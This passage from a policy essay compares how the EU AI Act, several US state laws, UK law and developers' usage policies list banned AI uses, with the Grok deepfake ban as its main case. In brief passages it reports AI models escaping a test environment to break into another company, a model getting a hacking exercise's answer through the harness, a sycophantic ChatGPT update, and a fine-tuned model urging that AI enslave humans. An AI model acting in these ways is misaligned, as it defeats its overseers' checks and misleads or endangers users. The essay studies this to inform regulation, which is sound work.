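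On 11 September the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warned that such incidents were likely to recur (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

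In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers a model that is being tested, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

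A list of prohibited uses would have been a poor way to prevent this harm. OpenAI's researchers were using the models to find out how well the models could hack. Banning that use would have prevented the break-in, but only by stopping tests that reveal the danger, and the Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing. Banning "breaking into other companies' computers" would not have helped, because that is already a crime and no person at OpenAI decided to do it, so there was nobody for the ban to deter.

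A law could instead require developers to isolate their tests properly, watch what the models do and report any escape. Such rules can be as specific as any list, but they govern how a developer runs a model, whatever the model is for.

Researchers had described the general problem years earlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed systems that satisfy the literal wording of a goal in ways nobody wanted, such as a cleaning robot that switches off its vision so that it sees no mess. OpenAI reported a small real example in September 2024. The target of a hacking exercise failed to start, and the model got the answer through the software that ran the exercise.

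### What people use the models for

Developers can see what people do with their models, so a legislator might hope to build a list of uses from that data. For the largest published study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI staff and academic economists used automated classifiers on about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year.

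ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, so even the 1.9% about relationships and personal matters came to nearly 50 million messages a day.

Use of Anthropic's Claude looks different. In the first report of Anthropic's Economic Index, from February 2025, about 37% of conversations concerned computing and mathematical work. In its June 2025 study of emotional conversations, these made up 2.9% of use, with companionship and role-play together below 0.5%. The Index's January 2026 report identified more than 3,000 distinct work tasks in conversations from November 2025, and the ten most common made up 24% of use. A list could easily cover those ten, but the rest of use is spread over thousands of tasks, many of them too rare to justify their own rule under Kaplow's reasoning about costs.

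Public discussion is a poor substitute for this data. When Marc Zao-Sanders ranked uses of generative AI for *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, largely from online forum posts, therapy and companionship came first. People may post more about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that fixed a spreadsheet.

But the usage studies have gaps where legislators most need information. OpenAI's study left out users who said they were under 18, the group at the centre of the worry about self-harm, and banned accounts, which is where one would look for criminals. No developer can study conversations with an open-weight model running on someone else's machine. The studies also sort conversations by topic, so a request to undress a classmate in a photo might count as image editing. And use can change faster than researchers publish, as Grok's fourteenfold jump in nine days showed.

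### Attempts to predict harm

Researchers have tested in several experiments whether people can think of harms in advance. A team from Georgia Tech and Google built Farsight, a tool that gives people designing an AI application a list of possible harms written by a language model, along with news reports of related incidents. In their 2024 study of 42 such designers, participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using it. The researchers did not measure whether those harms later occurred, so the study provides little evidence about how accurate the predictions were.

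For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. One question was when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most did not expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model reached that level in spring 2025. The experts foresaw the danger but misjudged its timing by at least five years, an error that could easily lead a legislature to delay a rule.

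In another case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before publication found this result highly unexpected.

Forecasters also raise false alarms. Croft quoted experts who thought a deepfake released the night before the 2020 US presidential election could tip the result, but none did. The 2018 report on malicious use included a scenario in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a finance ministry, which has not happened. There seems to be no study that takes a full set of advance warnings and counts how many came true, so nobody can say how often predictions of AI harm are generally right.

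### Sorting the harms

| Harm | Early public warning | Large-scale case | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images without consent | 2017 | 2019 (thousands of videos), 2026 (millions of images) | Labelling only | Labelling only, until the 2026 ban |
| Emotional reliance and self-harm | 1976 | 2025 | Not named | Not named |
| Voice-clone fraud | 2018 | 2024 | Labelling only | Labelling only |
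| AI-run cyberattacks | 2018 | 2025 | Not named | Named as a risk |
| Help with biological weapons | 2023 | None publicly known | Not named | Named as a risk |
| Models escaping from tests | 2016 | 2026 | Not named | Loss of control named as a risk |

*Foreseen and listed.* None of the six harms was on a list of banned or high-risk uses in 2021 or 2024, but lists should also be judged by the harms they did include. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs, and the 2021 proposal put recruitment on its high-risk list. In early 2020 the *New York Times* revealed that Clearview AI had collected billions of faces from the internet. The 2021 proposal did not ban this, but the 2024 Act did. Lists have done best with uses like these, for which a company builds or buys a particular system.

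Some harms were foreseen but not listed. Sexual images were in this group until 2026. Voice-clone fraud still is, and so are AI-run cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, which the Act treats as risks of a model and not as banned uses. Emotional reliance fits the group least well, because the user chooses to have a conversation and the harm is a by-product.

Some harms are not uses of a model. The clearest example is the Hugging Face break-in. Others are the theft of a model's parameters and a medical summary that leaves out an allergy.

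### Was any major harm truly unforeseen?

The table supports the view that all of these harms were foreseen. Every large-scale case in it followed a public warning, which came about half a century earlier for emotional reliance and ten years earlier for models escaping from tests. Even the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI called unprecedented, resembled something OpenAI had seen on a small scale two years earlier.

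However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. People have warned about so many things that anyone who starts from a known harm will nearly always find somebody who predicted it. A legislator in 2021 had to start from all the warnings, which included both the exploding robot and the cloned voice, and pick out the few that deserved a rule.

The best evidence of real surprise comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had not fully recognised how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago". It had better data on this than any regulator, and Weizenbaum's warning had been in print for nearly fifty years. The malicious answers from the model trained on flawed code are stronger evidence that experts can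 miss how a harm comes about, but they were found in a laboratory and did no known damage outside it.

People foresaw the kinds of harm fairly well, but were less accurate about who would be involved, when the harms would occur and how large they would be. How much this weakens a list of banned uses depends on the harm. A legislator in 2021 could have banned tools that undress real people in images without knowing that the supplier would be xAI. A general warning about emotional reliance is not enough, because a rule has to specify what the chatbot must not do. Even a perfect forecast of the Hugging Face break-in, including its date and target, would not have given a legislator a use to ban.

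## How have the EU's lists coped with general-purpose models?

Article 5 of the AI Act lists banned practices, such as recognising employees' emotions at work, with narrow exceptions. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which are lawful if the companies involved meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. Legislators drafted both lists with single-purpose systems in mind and added separate rules for general-purpose models later.

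### What the lists cover

Article 5 originally had eight entries and has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers selling a system, putting it into service and using it, so a company that used a general-purpose assistant to judge its employees' moods from their faces on video calls would break the law, whatever the assistant's supplier had intended. Most entries describe what somebody does with a system, but the entry on manipulation also covers techniques that have the *effect* of distorting people's behaviour and causing significant harm. Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

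Annex III covers eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it matches a use listed there, and the European Commission's draft guidelines treat the list of uses as exhaustive. The list covers a system that scores a self-employed designer's personal credit but not one that scores a company, even if it also assesses the owner backing the company's loan. It includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance.

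With two exceptions, the entries in Annex III depend on what a system is "intended to be used" for, which the supplier has to settle before putting it on the market. This is awkward for a general assistant. Since the draft guidelines hold suppliers to what they advertise, an assistant sold for every task could be high-risk for marking exams, scoring credit and assessing asylum claims, and the supplier would have to show that it was accurate enough for each. Few suppliers would choose this if they could consistently exclude those uses instead, in which case the assistant would not be high-risk even though it could still mark an exam just as well.

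A supplier can also exempt a system that matches a listed use, for example because it only carries out a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. The supplier makes this assessment itself and enters the system in a public EU database. The European Digital Rights network (EDRi) and eight other groups object in their joint paper *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that suppliers no longer have to publish their reasons for an exemption there. Suppliers cannot avoid classification by splitting a system into parts. If several AI agents work together to rank job applicants, the draft guidelines treat them as one high-risk system.

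### The models get their own rules

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, although OpenAI had been offering access to GPT-3 since June 2020. The proposal mentioned "pre-trained models" only in a recital, under which their suppliers should cooperate, as appropriate, with the companies that built systems on them. A model without a stated purpose did not match anything on either list, so the duties fell on whoever gave it a purpose.

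A November 2021 draft from the Slovenian presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, provided that selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the Act. The Council's negotiating position, adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, would instead have required any general-purpose system that *might* serve a high-risk use to meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them. A supplier could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. It would also have to act against any misuse it detected or heard about.

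The Council in effect stretched the high-risk list to cover general-purpose systems. Parliament, which adopted its position on 14 June 2023, instead proposed a duty of care for developers of "foundation models", meaning models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. These developers would have had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, whatever anyone used the model for.

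In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough for foundation models, but on 9 December negotiators agreed to binding rules. Parliament endorsed the deal in March 2024 and the Council in May, according to European Sources Online.

The final Act adopted neither position in full. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

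The two lists still apply to systems, so one product can come under both sets of rules, as the law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models*. OpenAI has to follow both for ChatGPT. The new rules brought models under the Act but did not make the lists cover them any better. A developer can document its model perfectly and still supply a chatbot that does something harmful that neither list mentions.

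### When a deployer changes the purpose

Suppose a secondary school subscribes to a general assistant whose supplier has consistently excluded high-risk uses, then sets it up to mark final exams. Evaluating learning outcomes is on the high-risk list, so under Article 25 the school has changed the system's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

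The 2021 proposal would not have covered the school, because its rule on changed purposes applied only to systems that were already high-risk. The final text covers systems that were not high-risk, expressly including general-purpose ones. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, warns that companies have to anticipate when a new use will move a system into a stricter category.

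Like the haulage firm that repurposed its hiring tool, the school could not count on the supplier's help, because the supplier had ruled out high-risk uses. A school that understood this would probably either avoid using the assistant for marking or not mention that it did.

Companies that build high-risk products on someone else's model are in a better position. Article 25 requires the model's developer to agree with them in writing on the information and technical access they need to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Since the Omnibus, a supplier that fails to cooperate can also face a fine.

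Article 5 already applies directly to deployers, so no such transfer of responsibility is necessary. But private users are not deployers, so someone who misuses a chatbot at home is subject only to other laws, such as criminal law.

### How each list changes

The Commission can add a use to Annex III through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers legislators have given it. Under Article 7, the use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. If neither objects, no new vote is needed.

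This procedure is quicker than legislation, but it may not be available yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the power applies only from 2 December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules that the Omnibus postponed. The Commission cannot use it to add a ninth area. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission does not have to report on whether the areas need changing until August 2028, and then every four years.

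Only new legislation can change Article 5. The Commission has to propose it, and Parliament and the Council have to agree. This is slow, but it stops officials from banning products on their own. The Commission must assess every year whether either list needs amending.

The first such assessment, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), is dated 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. Its evidence was older. Officials consulted the member states in May and June 2025 and the public that June and July, and sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, covering January 2024 to May 2025. The millions of images that Grok generated around New Year 2026 came too late to be included.

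Almost half the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and around two thirds of those concerned practices that Article 5 banned or might need to ban. The database relies mostly on news reports, so these proportions partly reflect what journalists choose to cover.

Most member states saw no need to change Article 5. They pointed out that its enforcement rules would not apply until August 2026, so nobody had much experience of how the bans worked. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 respondents to the public consultation proposed new bans. One government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, but the Commission thought other laws probably dealt with that well enough.

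The Commission found a gap for sexual deepfakes. It concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people could not apply. Those bans concern systems that lead people into harmful behaviour, and a fake nude picture of a woman does not lead her to do anything.

The review also looked at chatbots that offer therapy or companionship. Some count as medical devices and the most harmful might already fall under Article 5, but most of the others do not match any high-risk use. The Commission decided to keep monitoring them. If it later wanted to list them, it probably could not use Article 7, because none of the eight areas covers mental health or companionship. Political deepfakes would be easier to add, since elections already fall within one area. For general-purpose chatbots, the fixed areas may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the speed of the procedure.

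### The ban on intimate images

The first additions to Article 5 came through the Omnibus, a bill mainly about simplification and later deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A second entry bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

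A supplier can break either ban in two ways. The simpler way is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, like an app advertised as removing clothes from photographs. This part of each ban is an ordinary entry on a prohibited-use list.

The other covers systems that their suppliers meant for something else. Such a system is illegal if its design, training or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the system from producing the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and must correct misuse that the supplier observes or that others report.

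This part of the ban imposes a duty of care on suppliers. It specifies what their systems must not produce but leaves them to work out how to prevent it. Recital 12 suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse, but requires none of these. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so a filter that is adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028.

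Courts similarly ask in negligence cases whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm and took reasonable care to avoid it. But people usually can't sue for negligence until somebody is hurt. Here the supplier breaks the law by putting an inadequately protected system on the market, so a regulator can act before anyone is hurt.

Grok shows why intended purpose alone would not have been enough. xAI could say that it built a general chatbot and users chose to ask for the pictures. Under the new test, it would matter much more that users could repeatedly get such pictures just by asking. The Omnibus also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of enforcing the Act against suppliers whose systems run on their own models or are built into very large online platforms. Grok on X appears to fit both descriptions.

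Even so, the ban would miss many of the pictures that caused the outcry. It covers realistic depictions of sexual activity or of intimate parts, including exposed buttocks and female breasts. Recital 12 excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, so an ordinary bikini picture would usually be lawful under this entry, however humiliating the woman found it. A ban on all swimwear edits would have caught clothes shops' virtual fitting rooms, but anyone who judges the narrower ban by the total number of sexualised images Grok made will overestimate what it can stop.

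If one determined user tricked a well-protected chatbot after hours of trying, the chatbot would probably still be lawful, because the test requires a reproducible outcome, not perfect safeguards. If that user then published the trick and the supplier did nothing, the supplier would be in a much weaker position. Under Recital 12, safeguards should allow for foreseeable workarounds, and suppliers should respond to reports.

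Open-weight models are harder to correct because a supplier can quickly add a filter to its own website but cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. The recital therefore requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the supplier released the system. The regulation does not specify whether fine-tuning a model on pornography counts as "significant technical modification". Because Article 5 applies to systems, a developer that publishes only a model's parameters could argue that it has not supplied one.

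Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material, so a designer who gets such an image by accident does not break it, even if the supplier should have had better safeguards. The entry on child abuse material also allows police work and safety testing where national law provides a defence. Without this exception, a company testing whether its image generator blocked such requests could itself break the law if the generator produced the material.

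### Twelve months from proposal to ban

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 did not change Article 5. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the additions to the article came from political groups in Parliament and from several governments.

| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus, without the ban | 0 |
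| 26 February 2026 | Governments' comments are due; Spain has proposed a ban by now | 3 |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council reach agreement | 5 |
| 8 July 2026 | Date of the final regulation | 7 |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication | 8 |
| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force | 8 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies | 12 |

In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland supported using the Omnibus for a ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Belgium and Slovenia backed the aim of Spain's proposal, but Belgium did not want it to delay the Omnibus and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws. Finland opposed adding any bans because it feared they would slow the bill down.

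Finland had reason to worry about time, because the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 and the Omnibus had to become law before then to postpone them. This deadline probably helped the ban, since both institutions badly needed to finish the bill that contained it. Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

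The ban applied about eleven months after requests to Grok surged on 31 December 2025. That is fast for EU legislation, since the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to signature. But it depended on a suitable bill already being under negotiation. If the surge had come a year later, the Commission would have had to propose a separate amendment or wait for another bill. The ban also came about nine years after the first public warnings about such images, in 2017.

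### Was the ban rushed?

EDRi accepts that the harm is severe but argues that legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure. In its view, a new ban should have come out of the yearly review under Article 112, with an assessment of the alternatives and proper consultation of the people affected. Its June 2026 paper urged Parliament to reject the whole Omnibus, largely because the Omnibus delayed or weakened safeguards.

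Two months earlier, one of its signatories, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, had strongly supported adding non-consensual sexualised deepfakes to the bans in Article 5. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that existing laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act mainly deal with how such pictures spread and not with the tools that make them. The two positions are compatible, since a group can want a ban and still dislike how legislators passed it.

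The complaint about procedure is only partly convincing. The yearly review cannot change Article 5 by itself, so the Commission would still have needed a bill that Parliament and the Council accepted. In the review, the Commission also reached much the same conclusion about the gap, but published it thirteen days after negotiators had agreed to fill it. Waiting for the review would have made sense only if it had led to better drafting. It might have, because in its consultation the Commission asked about the lists in general and did not ask sex workers, victims or developers of image tools about the wording of this ban.

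EDRi's other main objection is to the wording. It fears that vague ideas of intimacy will affect consensual adult content, sexual health information and security research, and that a supplier could become liable just because someone jailbreaks its general-purpose system.

Legislators answered some of this in the recitals. They justified the ban partly as a way to clarify suppliers' and deployers' obligations (recital 11), which also helped to explain its place in a simplification bill. They defended it as proportionate because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows images made with consent, and requires only reasonable and adequate safeguards from suppliers of systems meant for other purposes (recital 14). They added that suppliers may keep developing the technical ability to generate images (recital 12).

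The legislators have the better argument on jailbreaks. A single successful jailbreak does not make a system illegal if its safeguards are otherwise adequate, and EDRi itself acknowledges that the final wording is meant to separate intended systems from unprotected ones.

The risk of excessive filtering is harder to dismiss. A general chatbot that receives a photograph usually cannot tell whether the person in it has agreed to a nude edit. If a supplier faces a fine of up to 7% of its turnover and is unsure what counts as adequate filtering, it has good reason to refuse every such request. That would matter very little to most users, but it would prevent an adult performer from lawfully using the tool to edit her own pictures.

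## How have US states, the UK and developers listed banned uses?

Texas passed a list of banned AI uses about a year before the EU added intimate images to Article 5. Whether the supplier of a general-purpose product breaks the Texas law depends almost entirely on what it intended, while a supplier can break the new EU ban without wanting anyone to make such images.

### Texas and intent

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (HB 149) became law on 22 June 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Some of its bans, codified in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), apply only to government bodies, which may not, for example, give people social scores that lead to unjustified treatment.

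The other bans apply to everyone. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Nobody may develop or distribute one with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes. The Act also bans systems intentionally built to hold sexual conversations while posing as a child.

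Suppose an employer tells a general assistant to reject every applicant over 50. The employer breaks the Act because it has deployed the assistant with the intent to discriminate. The assistant's developer does not, because a defendant is not liable when "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way. If the assistant marks older applicants down without any such instruction, probably nobody has broken the Act, since unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent.

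"Sole intent" is even harder to prove against the maker of a general product. An app that only undresses people in photographs could meet the test, but an image generator with other uses could hardly do so, even if its developer knew that thousands of people were using it to undress their classmates.

Still, the intent requirement gives developers clear notice and no reason to refuse lawful requests as a precaution. The Act also protects a company that discovers a violation through its own adversarial testing. Texas presumes that defendants used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although none of the bans requires such care. The wording is probably left over from an earlier bill, HB 1709, which would have imposed that duty.

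Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days' notice. If the company fixes the violation in that time and documents the fix, the attorney general can't sue. Fines run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

No enforcement action under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026, although a company could receive a notice and fix the problem without anyone else hearing of it. The attorney general can use the Act to demand information from a company only after receiving a complaint through an official web portal, which was not yet live in late May, according to Duane Morris' *Texas' AI Law Is Now in Effect* (2026).

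On 23 October 2026 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued OpenAI. His office alleged that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). These are almost exactly the harms in the Act's ban on encouraging suicide, violence and crime. But Paxton brought the case under consumer protection laws, accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT's safety deceptively (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*).

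Under the 2025 Act, Paxton would have to show that OpenAI aimed to encourage suicide, which even its harshest critics rarely allege. He also used Texas's older Deceptive Trade Practices Act against Netflix and Meta in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026). That older act names more than two dozen deceptive practices but also lets the attorney general act against deception in general. Congress combined a list with an open phrase in much the same way in 1914.

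The older law also gives the official who enforces it a lot of discretion. Paxton asked for an order that would block minors from ChatGPT and require OpenAI to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models. No Texas statute on AI contains either requirement. Klibanoff notes that Paxton was running for the US Senate with heavy backing from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, and that Texas had taken no action over Grok's sexual images.

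### When is a chatbot a therapist or a companion?

Other states have passed laws that each cover a single use. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Professionals may use AI for paperwork, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.

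Illinois's ban on AI therapy defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. Read literally, that definition covers a general assistant that talks a student through a panic attack every night. But the law exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and a developer that never advertises therapy would surely rely on that exemption. The ban therefore works best against products marketed as therapy. Ash, an app sold for AI therapy, stopped serving people in Illinois, who could still use ChatGPT for the same problems. If Ash had better safeguards, some of them may be worse off.

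Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots has a broader test. It covers a chatbot if the supplier says it can provide therapy or help with mental health conditions, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. A supplier could not avoid the law just by keeping the word "therapy" out of its advertising. Utah mainly requires disclosure and restricts advertising and the sale of users' data, so a broad definition burdens suppliers less there than it would in Illinois.

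New York and California regulate companion chatbots without banning them. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users at intervals that they are talking to a machine (California requires reminders every three hours for users known to be minors). The two states define companion chatbots differently, which is important for general assistants.

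New York's law, in effect since November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant with its memory switched on can do all three. However, the law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A developer that sells its assistant as a work tool could fairly argue that the law does not apply, even if users discuss personal matters with it.

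California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, instead defines the chatbots it covers by their capabilities. It covers a chatbot that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT is unlikely to qualify for that exclusion, since OpenAI's usage study found tens of millions of messages a day about relationships and personal matters. The definition probably covers most general assistants with a memory, and people injured by a violation can sue.

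California's definition can be this broad because the duties are light, and a crisis procedure does little harm to someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet. In September 2025 the legislature also sent Governor Gavin Newsom AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Few developers could rule that out for a general-purpose model. Newsom vetoed the bill in October, arguing that it might end up banning minors from using such products altogether.

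Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026. Washington's law also restricts manipulative techniques that keep minors in an emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as prompting them to come back for companionship. This restriction is easier to apply to a general assistant than most definitions of a companion, because a regulator can look for the prompts without first deciding what kind of product the assistant is. However, the restriction does not help teenagers who come back unprompted.

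### Britain drops the sole-purpose test

The UK government had already promised to ban "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people, when Grok's images caused an outcry in January 2026. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote that the ban would cover only apps whose sole purpose was to make such images without consent. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, warned that it might not cover Grok, according to MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026). The online safety charity SWGfL objected that even a "primary purpose" test would let a service call nudification a feature and "embed it among other tools".

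Ministers changed the test within weeks. The offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has been in force since 29 June 2026. It covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a "thing", which can be a program or an online service, for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the supplier made or supplied the thing for that use, so the supplier's own intention is not decisive. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

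A supplier has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make such images without consent. In their *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026), the Home Office and Ministry of Justice describe the offence as one of strict liability, so prosecutors do not have to prove a guilty mind, only that the defendant made or supplied the thing and that the reasonable-person test is met. The defendant must then prove that it took all reasonable steps. The departments consider this fair because a supplier knows what safeguards it built, whereas prosecutors would struggle to prove that it had left some out.

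It is still uncertain whether the offence covers Grok. The ministers responsible for the bill wrote that it would capture all intimate image generators, including AI models and bots (Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). But a jury would have to accept that xAI supplied a general-purpose chatbot "for use as" a generator of fake nudes. That would be much easier to accept if there were evidence that the company had advertised the feature, or had left it running after learning what people did with it. The case against a photo editor that somebody misused once would be weak. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for police published on 15 October, does not bind the courts.

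The EU's version is clearer for general products because it depends on whether the images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, not on what the system is "for". The British offence is harsher on those it covers, since directors who consented to the offence can go to prison. But Parliament extended it to acts overseas only by British nationals and bodies formed under UK law, so it is unclear what prosecutors could do about an American company whose staff and servers are all in the United States.

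A separate offence applies to users. Under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, it has been a crime since 6 February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence applies whatever tool they use, so the breadth of a general-purpose model doesn't make it harder to apply. Finding the user is difficult, however, and IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymous accounts, platforms' control of the data and national borders can all hinder prosecutions.

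For child abuse images, Parliament kept a test based on what a tool is for. Offenders take an ordinary image model and fine-tune it on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material online, discovered a page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. At the time, the law banned the images but not the models.

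Under section 72 of the Act, it will be a crime to make, possess or supply a thing "made or adapted for use" in creating child abuse images. The maximum sentence will be five years in prison. This offence and its equivalents for Scotland and Northern Ireland were not yet in force in late August 2026. According to the factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers when offenders misuse their models.

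A purpose test suits these models much better than it suits Grok. Someone who has fine-tuned a model on pictures of one child has turned a general product into a specialised one, and the altered file is evidence of it. Police can act on possession alone, before anyone makes an image. The offence doesn't cover a general model that produces such images without fine-tuning. The Act addresses that gap by letting ministers authorise organisations to test models without breaking the law, but one peer complained in the Lords that this was "permission, not obligation" (Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*).

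Ministers also gained a power to regulate illegal AI-generated content without a new Act, but they had not used it by mid-October, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The power could eventually let them fill gaps faster than Parliament can.

### Developers' own lists

Developers keep prohibited-use lists too, and users accept them as terms of service. In 2024 Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* counted 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers. The lists varied widely, so switching models could put a company's product in breach of contract. Developers also published little about how they enforced the lists.

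Developers' main policies all ban the worst uses, such as weapons of mass destruction and child abuse images, but differ more on ordinary ones. OpenAI's policy, as revised in October 2025, bars people from automating high-stakes decisions in areas like employment and housing without human review. In a similar set of fields, Anthropic requires a qualified professional to review the output and the business to disclose that it used AI. Since September 2025, these requirements have applied only to products that consumers use directly. Meta's policy for its open-weight Llama models prohibits the unlicensed practice of any profession, including medicine.

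OpenAI's revision also prohibits "tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without a licensed professional's involvement. When people concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions, the company's head of health AI replied that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. A user who relies on ChatGPT as a therapist may be breaking the terms even though it still answers. The clause probably shifts responsibility to the user more than it prevents the use.

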